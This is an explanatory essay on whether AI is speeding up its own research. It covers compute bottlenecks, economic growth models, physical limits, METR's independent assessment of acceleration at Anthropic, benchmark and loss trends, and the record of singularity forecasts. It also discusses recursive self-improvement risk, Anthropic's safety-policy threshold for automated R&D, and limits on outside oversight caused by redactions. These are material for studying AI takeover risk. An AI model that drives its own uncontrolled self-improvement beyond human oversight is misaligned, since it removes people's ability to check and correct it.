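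### Can better researchers use fewer experiments?

Until recently, nobody had directly tested whether a better researcher needs less computing power. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts the same eight research tasks. Each participant chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100, a chip widely used for AI, for up to 40 hours.

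The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% range 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing power to reach the same score. In Forethought's formula, this kind of skill has the same effect as multiplying K, so it raises the limit itself. With a σ of 0.71, a multiplier of 2.3 would raise the fastest possible progress from about 6 times today's pace to about 13 times.

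This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing power they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no sign of accelerating. So AI is learning to match experts with fewer experiments much faster than it is learning to surpass their results. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' chosen solutions and found no newly invented components, but the human solutions had none either.

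The tasks were small and gave quick, clear feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The results support the claim that skill can replace computing power in small experiments, but do not show that it can at the scale of the largest models.

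Extra computing power can also be useless to a researcher who plans experiments badly. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) moved an AI research agent to faster chips and found no consistent improvement, which it attributes to poor experimental design. The average automated review score of the agent's papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26. A much better agent might design its experiments well and then run short of chips.

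Even with good experiments and plenty of chips, companies would still have to wait for models to train, which can take three months or more for the largest ones. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could keep improving an existing model instead of starting again, or train the next one more efficiently. They add that nobody knows how far either approach can go.

### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

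Other sciences cannot run their experiments on chips alone. In 2008 Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" on his blog, The Technium, for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was responding to a claim that even humans could probably overcome the obstacles to a singularity if they had hundreds of years to think about them. Kelly argued that no mind, however clever, could work out how cells age just by reading existing papers, because the answer isn't in them. Nor could it get nuclear fusion working in a day just by thinking about it. He expected superhuman AI to speed up discovery, but only through experiments, prototypes and failures, which take time.

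More intelligence would not make patients age faster, so some medical trials would still take years. Suppose an AI system takes an afternoon to design a drug that is meant to prevent a disease over ten years. Testing whether it does would take ten years, even if the system ran a thousand trials at once. The system might find an early sign in the blood that predicts the disease, but someone would have to show that the sign was reliable, which could require another long trial. More intelligence would help most in avoiding bad trials.

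Kelly's objection is strong against instant change but weaker against rapid change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) measures research effort as C^γ × P^(1 − γ), where C is the amount of thinking and P is the other inputs. It sets γ at 0.7 because wages make up about 70% of spending on research and development. If thinking increased a thousandfold while the other inputs stayed the same, research effort would rise about 126-fold.

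However, the formula corresponds to a σ of 1, which means it includes no limit like those in the table above. Much of the wage bill also pays for hands-on work, which the same paper partly acknowledges by saying that thinking is not the same as human labour. The figure of 126 is therefore what would follow if Kelly were wrong about bottlenecks, and it is not evidence that he is.

The paper also argues that a fixed lag of a few years would delay rapid technological progress but not prevent it. This is true if many projects can wait at the same time. But if each experiment depends on the result of the last, the delays add up, so five three-year trials take fifteen years.

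Kelly's objection is weak in mathematics, where a computer can often check a result almost immediately. Progress could therefore become very uneven. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI might solve old problems in mathematics while messier fields move slowly. Chan and colleagues describe a dangerous version of this imbalance, in which AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

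### Tasks that resist automation

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, first published as a working paper in 2017. In their model, producing goods and services requires many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, which means that more of one task is a poor replacement for another. As machines gradually take over tasks from people, the output of those tasks becomes cheap and plentiful, and people spend a smaller share of their income on it. Growth then comes to depend on whatever is essential but hard to improve.

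Farming, for example, employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% today. Productivity rose enormously, but people did not want many times more food. They spent the money they saved on other things, including health care and education, where productivity has grown much more slowly. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease.

Continuous automation can therefore produce steady growth instead of an explosion. In the model, growth settles at a constant rate if machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year. Aghion and his co-authors do find singularities when machines take over every task. The growth rate can keep rising if machines do all the work of production, and output can become infinite in a finite time if they also do all the research. Even a small set of tasks that only people can do prevents both results, provided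 the set stops shrinking.

### Nordhaus's tests

The Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in economic data. His paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* appeared as a working paper in 2015 and in a journal in 2021. He described two ways computing could make the whole economy accelerate. Consumers might shift their spending towards goods computing makes cheaper, which is close to Quiggin's question about demand. Or computers and other capital might replace labour so easily that producers no longer depended on the supply of workers.

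Each possibility would show up in economic statistics. If capital could easily replace labour, capital's share of national income should rise, capital should grow faster than output, and productivity growth should speed up. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, because most of his tests came out negative. Productivity growth, for example, had not accelerated. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock had both risen, but too slowly to bring a singularity before about 2100.

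These tests are useful because they could have given the opposite answer, but they are designed to detect a gradual change in the whole economy. An intelligence explosion could begin inside a few companies and barely affect national statistics until late in the process. Nordhaus's data also end before today's AI systems spread.

Cunningham and colleagues cite more recent evidence from a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. Those gains would be useful but far short of a singularity. Executives' forecasts are weak evidence about a technology that changes this quickly, but their reports about the past deserve more weight.

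### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products. A new model can appear in months, but organisations need much longer to change their habits, rules and equipment.

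"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they rebuilt factories around the flow of production, with separate motors for separate machines, which took about forty years. Mistakes also slow adoption where the stakes are high. In one study, a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases. Hospitals therefore have good reason to test AI carefully, even if developers can produce new versions quickly.

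Political opposition can slow the supply of AI as well as its use. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The comparison with electricity may overstate the delay. Owners had to rebuild their factories to use electric motors, but an AI system can work through software that a company already has, and it can help with the reorganisation. The argument for delay applies least to AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research almost immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore make a good case against a sudden economic singularity, but a weaker one against a sudden improvement in AI itself. An economy could keep growing at its usual rate for some time while the AI systems in a few laboratories became far more capable.

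### The case for explosive growth despite bottlenecks

Before fertility fell, extra output supported a larger population, which in turn produced more. The best economic case for explosive growth relies on restoring this loop with AI and robots that can do every kind of work, since extra output would pay for more of them. It does not require infinitely fast thinking.

If three dollars' worth of such machines produce one dollar of output a year, and their owners reinvest half of it, the stock of machines grows by about 17% a year, before wear and tear. If better technology cut the cost of the machines by two-thirds, the stock would grow by 50% a year. This growth doesn't require any single experiment or construction project to become a thousand times faster.

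Aghion and his co-authors' model supports this reply if automation is complete, but an obvious objection is that some tasks will always need people. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes an argument that automated AI researchers would solve the remaining problems in automating everything else. By itself this is only a hope, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes it more precise by applying the same kind of task model to AI research.

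In that paper, the limit on research output rises as the share of tasks that only people can do falls. If *h* is this share, the limit is

h^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the human researchers could produce alone. If σ is zero, so that every task is strictly necessary, and people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, the limit is ten. This is the same answer as in the ten-day job, although here the researchers whom automation frees all move to the remaining tasks. With a σ of 0.61, the value used in the paper, the limit is about 370. A tenth of the work can therefore hold back the rest much less when people can partly replace one task with more of another.

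The limit also keeps rising if *h* keeps shrinking. Research can therefore accelerate without ever becoming fully automatic, provided AI's capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. The paper uses the length of the tasks that AI can complete to estimate how fast the human share is shrinking. In its central estimate, automation is proceeding more than three times as fast as an explosion requires, while efficiency is improving only just fast enough. When the paper varied its assumptions at random, an explosion followed in 49% of cases.

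This counters the claim that any remaining human task would prevent an intelligence explosion. It does not address the objection about computing power, because the model leaves out experiments. The model also assumes that the last tasks will be automated as steadily as the earlier ones, though people may have left the hardest until last.

### Energy and physics

Physics sets limits that no economic arrangement can remove. Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, so engineers cannot keep shrinking them for long. Packing more transistors into the same area also produces more heat. In addition, a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

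These limits apply to the present way of making chips, and the limits on computation in general are much further away. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts and performs roughly a thousand trillion operations a second, so each operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, more than 200 million times Landauer's minimum for a single bit. A real operation erases many bits, so the gap is smaller than this, but still very large. Computers that avoided erasing information could in principle go below the minimum.

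Engineers may never get close to that limit with silicon. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that chips of the present type could become about 200 times more energy-efficient. At one doubling every two years, that would take about 15 years. Better software could add to this gain by getting more useful work from the same chips. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a physical system can be highly intelligent on that little power.

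Physical limits leave room for machines far above the human level, as Chalmers argued, but they rule out prolonged explosive growth. The world uses energy at an average rate of about 20 trillion watts, while the Earth receives about 170,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 30% a year, the rate of economic growth that Davidson's 2021 report counts as explosive, it would equal all of that sunlight in about 35 years. After that, the economy could keep growing at that rate on Earth only if each unit of output needed less and less energy.

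## What has been measured of AI speeding up AI research

If the loop Good described has started, AI should be making researchers more productive, and their extra work should be making new models improve faster than earlier ones did. Several groups have measured both effects, but they know much more about how fast AI is improving than about why.

### Are researchers getting more done?

In the best-known early trial, run between February and June 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source programmers 20% slower. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, ran that trial and began a larger one with newer tools in August. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the new data are unreliable, mainly because many programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. METR had also cut the pay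 from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not time people properly when they ran several AI agents at once.

The trial also missed many of the tasks on which programmers expected AI to help most, so METR (2026) considers its later estimate a lower bound on the benefit. The 20% slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025 and is little evidence about those of late 2026. Trials like this are getting harder to run, because the people who gain most from AI are the least willing to work without it.

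Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa used a standard economic formula to estimate the effect on research as a whole. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, the researcher's total output would be 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times its old level.

Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold gain is really fourfold, and the formula gives 2 instead of 2.8. If AI uses four times as many, the formula gives 1.4. A line's worth also depends on its quality, and METR's *Notes* include a finding from March 2026 that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark.

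Asking researchers how much AI helps them is easy but unreliable. METR (2026) calls surveys "flawed but useful", and considers them flawed mainly because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. Anthropic relied on a survey in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and it provided little evidence about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

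Staff at Anthropic later reported that a newer model, Mythos, made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks the company to define the speed-up precisely and give its own view of it, and suggests that a third party run the surveys.

In September 2026 Anthropic published another measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. It reported that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. But the ratings behind these figures came from Anthropic's own models, and the share doesn't measure speed, since a team could hand a quarter of its projects to AI and finish them no sooner.

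### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All of these figures describe the work that goes into AI. To find out whether AI itself was improving faster, METR sent staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

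Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The table compares this score's growth since October 2025 with its growth in the earlier period.

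| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The main analysis implies that in one year Anthropic made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at its earlier pace. The range in the third row matters more than the confidence interval because it shows how much the estimate depends on the analysts' choices. At the bottom of that range, there is almost no acceleration.

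METR suggests two reasons why the figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic's models are also close to full marks on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to see.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and thinks other factors probably contributed when progress first accelerated in late 2025. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

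Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR says it could not discuss topics including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The published figures support the claim that scores are rising faster, but readers largely have to trust METR that AI is the main cause.

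METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR disclosed several weaknesses. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between safety research and making models more capable. During this period, a member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

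People at Anthropic do not all agree about the cause either. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) points out that two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring as one of the biggest factors. Another researcher preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

### What Anthropic had said in August

METR also compared its findings with what Anthropic had said publicly three months earlier. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products and that AI was making research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

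The private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. METR concluded that the public version understated what was happening, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

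The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either figure, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, provided that automation is a plausible cause. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In a securities filing early in November, which Cotra quotes, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold,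 based on what it expected from future models.

### A jump, a steeper line or an explosion

A year of unusually fast progress has at least three possible explanations. A single advance might have raised the scores once, after which progress returned to its old pace. The pace might have doubled and then held steady. Or the pace might still be rising because each model helps build the next one faster, as an intelligence explosion requires.

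Steady growth in AECI is already rapid progress because, as dprkay notes, a straight line in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the length of the tasks that AI can complete. A steeper straight line means a shorter but constant doubling time. The doubling time keeps shrinking only if the line bends upwards.

According to dprkay's reading of METR's chart, the score now rises by about 29 points a year, so it must have been rising by about 15 points a year before. The table shows three paths, with rounded figures, that all gain 30 points in the first year.

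| Time since the change | One jump of 15 points, then 15 a year | Steady 30 points a year | Pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 22.5 | 15 | 12.4 |
| 1 year | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 18 months | 37.5 | 45 | 54.9 |
| 2 years | 45 | 60 | 90 |
| 3 years | 60 | 90 | 210 |

The jump is the easiest path to rule out, because it puts most of the gain at the start. METR had one year of data, and the steady and accelerating paths are never more than about three points apart in the first year. Two versions of what is probably the same Anthropic model differ by more than half that amount. If the change began in October 2025, the two paths would be 10 points apart by April 2027 and 30 points apart by October 2027, assuming the benchmarks were still hard enough to measure the difference.

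The data from public models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos, with no other change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says there was a valid case for this reading, but argues that the data from Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR included, rule it out. dprkay agrees that a jump alone cannot explain the data, but finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend line 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well.

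Anthropic's own account supports the idea that part of the gain was a jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the first Mythos model, quotes the company as saying that the gains it could identify came from human research, not AI assistance. This does not contradict METR, which credits AI with most of the current speed-up but not with all the progress since October 2025. But some of the rise in the main analysis therefore had nothing to do with Good's loop.

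Anthropic might also have been catching up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the best scores across the industry began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, after companies had started to release reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. Nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Each company has therefore sped up once. AI agents were still too weak to have caused OpenAI's speedup, and nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should need a different explanation.

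This would also explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer. If OpenAI had already sped up in 2024, the industry as a whole was already moving fast in the earlier period, so the later one stands out less. METR's finding about training compute does not fully rule this out, because a company can move computing power from one kind of training to another without its total growing any faster. METR saw evidence that persuaded it otherwise, but outsiders cannot weigh that evidence against nostalgebraist's argument.

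The combined growth of several companies can accelerate even when no single company's growth does. Todd gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Combined growth sped up because Anthropic came to account for a larger share of the revenue.

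Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the shape of the trend more formally by fitting eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of AI ability. Epoch then checked how well each curve predicted later results that had not been used to fit it, mainly those from the following six months, and repeated the test as it added more data.

Three of the four measures showed clear acceleration. Across those three, a pair of straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and a lower one for other models, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. This is more consistent with nostalgebraist's explanation than with an explosion. However, several upward-bending curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch could not say exactly what kind of growth this was. Its data also end in April 2026, before most of the period that METR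 studied at Anthropic.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It is a set of unusual machine learning problems that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies have trained their models hardest. Epoch may have missed a change in WeirdML because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, but the result is still a reason not to assume that every ability is speeding up together.

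### Longer tasks

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model works on it. AXRP's *47*, a January 2026 podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, used the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes.

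METR first found that the length of task AI models can complete, which it calls their time horizon, doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that for more recent models it doubles about every three and a half months, or grows roughly tenfold a year.

This change in the trend is real, but most of it came too early to be good evidence for the loop. METR had already suspected in its original report that progress sped up in 2024. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, written when Grok 4 and GPT-5 were among the newest models, gives a simpler explanation. Companies were rapidly increasing the reinforcement learning in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. Once they use as much computing power for this as for the rest of training, they cannot keep increasing it so quickly. If so, the speedup would have moved the older trend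 forward by less than a year.

The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizon of any single model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis counted people's failed attempts, and a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Whether METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks remains untested. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

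The abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure as they improve, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). To find tasks that the newest models fail, METR has to use ones that take people longer to complete. Measurements would therefore become less precise just as the steady and accelerating paths began to separate.

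### Pretraining loss at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure that does not run out of hard questions. Before companies teach a language model to answer questions or reason, they pretrain it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that skill at this prediction underlies most of what modern AI can do, and proposes it as a common yardstick for developers.

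The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that came next, so lower is better. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely options, and the 0.76 model's to a choice among 2.1.

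In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.91 to 0.80 would take five years at the earlier rate and eight and a half months at the later one.

The sevenfold figure probably exaggerates the change. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released at most about a year apart. The first of the two lines takes more than three and a half years to fall that far, so progress on this measure must have been very slow for a long time after GPT-4. The pace in 2026 is at most about twice as fast as it was between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but they show how much the comparison depends on which years are used as the baseline.

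OpenAI's improvement is still striking because its line became steeper over time. In the scaling laws researchers have found, each equal reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of computing power than the one before, so the line would flatten for a company whose computing power grew at a constant rate.

The figures are also evidence that reasoning does not explain every recent speed-up. Reasoning in steps does not lower a model's perplexity, so OpenAI must have improved the pretraining itself. But the curve alone cannot show whether loss fell faster because of larger training runs, better data or better methods, or whether any better methods came from people or from AI. It also does not cover what companies do to a model after pretraining, where much of the progress of 2024 and 2025 took place.

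### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have made the researchers there far more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in three steps.

1. Better algorithms and more training compute both make models more capable. METR found that compute was not growing any faster, so algorithms must account for the whole speed-up. If each used to supply half of the progress, algorithms would now have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
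2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour. Making it two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, Cotra guesses that the researchers need to be about ten times as fast as they would be without AI.

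When Cotra describes a tenfold speed-up, she means that researchers now get something like ten working days for every day that passes, not that each has nine extra colleagues. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is surprisingly close to her own estimate.

The match is weak support because staff surveys are so unreliable and the second step depends on an unconfirmed assumption. If labour replaces experiments less easily than Cotra assumes, the required speed-up is much larger. One study found an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 in manufacturing. At that value, tripling the progress in algorithms would take about 26 times as much labour instead of nine. If that is implausible, something other than AI may have caused part of the acceleration.

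Cotra's larger concern is that the gains could compound, with better models speeding up researchers further. A naive extrapolation then reaches superintelligence within a year. It assumes that the extra help grows faster than the difficulty of the research (r above 1). A doubled pace does not show this, and Cunningham and colleagues judged in July 2026 that the feedback was still too weak.

The forecasters' record is a reason for caution in predicting either a large or a small further speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR's central estimate is right, a well-informed observer underestimated the speed-up by a wide margin within a single year.

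### Choosing what to work on

Nearly all of these measurements concern well-specified tasks, in which someone has already decided what to do and how to recognise success. Research also involves deciding which problems are worth working on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can work out how to solve a vaguely described engineering problem, and can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but remains far behind them in choosing goals. Anthropic regards this as the gap between today's AI and a system that could design its successor by itself.

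METR similarly found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it soon might. So far, then, AI has sped up a process that people still direct. If their judgement improves no faster than before, it will increasingly limit the pace of research as AI takes over the other work. METR looked for bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether human judgement was among those it considered.

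## The dates predicted, and whether the singularity has begun

Forecasters have attached dates to the singularity since the 1960s, and several of those dates have passed. Some forecasters predicted a computer as powerful as a brain, and others predicted a mind far beyond any human's. The table lists the event each forecaster named.

| Forecaster | What was to happen | When | Status in December 2026 |
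|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Someone builds a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity | By 2000, "more probable than not" | Failed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Supercomputers have enough computing power for human-level AI | Before 2010 | Depends on how much computing the brain does |
| Vinge, 1993 | Someone creates greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | The singularity | 2021 | Failed, and Yudkowsky later disowned it |
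| Moravec, 1998 | Human-level AI, then intelligence far beyond human | 2040, then 2050 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open, and depends on the test |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity, with people merging with their machines | 2045 | Open |

Whether Moravec's first forecast came true depends on which estimate of the brain's power is used. Moravec put it at about ten trillion calculations per second, and the fastest supercomputer in late 2010 was about 250 times as powerful as that, so the forecast came true by his figure. It failed by Kurzweil's estimate, which made the same machine only about an eighth as powerful as the brain. In either case the hardware did not bring human-level AI, which supports Vinge's later suspicion that software was the harder problem.

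Vinge gave two versions of his date. In the abstract of his 1993 essay, he wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. He was more careful in the main text, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years. To avoid a deadline that kept moving, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away.

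Kurzweil's two dates also refer to different things, the first to what a machine can do and the second to the scale of machine intelligence. He has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that human judges who exchange messages with it will be unable to tell it from a person. *The Singularity Is Near* predicts that the machine intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence was in 2005, though there is no agreed way to measure this.

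### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil has put dates on many of his predictions, so other people can check them. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and scored them himself. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86% of the total, a figure that others often repeat, according to Luu's *Futurist predictions*.

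Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was not satisfied with any of the scores he could find, so he judged ten randomly chosen predictions himself. He found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. He then recruited volunteers to judge 172 predictions on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. His *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports results from nine direct volunteers and a separate group from Youtopia, a volunteering website. In 2020 he repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions with 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 judgements.

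| Predictions for | Judges | Number of predictions | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 2%, with 12% partly correct |
| 2009 | Nine direct volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 105 | about 24% | about 65% |

Timing explains a small part of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the others. He calls a prediction "essentially correct" if it was likely to come true within a year or two, which he considers fair because the book gave its predictions by decade. For example, he had predicted a 20-petaflop supercomputer by 2009, and IBM was building one to start work in 2012. Without these cases, his score would still be 78%, nearly twice what the direct volunteers gave him.

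Most of the gap comes from how Kurzweil interprets his own predictions. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct partly because people carried phones and music players in their pockets. He had also predicted that people would typically have a dozen computers "on and around their bodies". To reach that number, he counted the printer on a desk and suggested that each core of a processor might count too. A commenter on Armstrong's results observed that Kurzweil seems to call a thing "common" once anyone can buy it.

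The scores also depend on how the predictions are divided. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, which gave Kurzweil credit for predicting that local roads would change little. A stricter reader, who accepted a prediction only if every part of it was basically right, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10–20%.

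The volunteers may have made mistakes too, for instance by not knowing about products that had just gone on sale. But their scores deserve more weight than Kurzweil's, because he was scoring his own predictions and both groups of volunteers scored him below half. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* also found his predictions hard to score.

A score of 30 or 40% is hard to interpret. Armstrong thinks even 30% is much better than chance, and calls Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at assessing himself. But nobody has worked out what score chance would give, because some of the predictions were bold and others were nearly certain. Many also depend on chips getting cheaper, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

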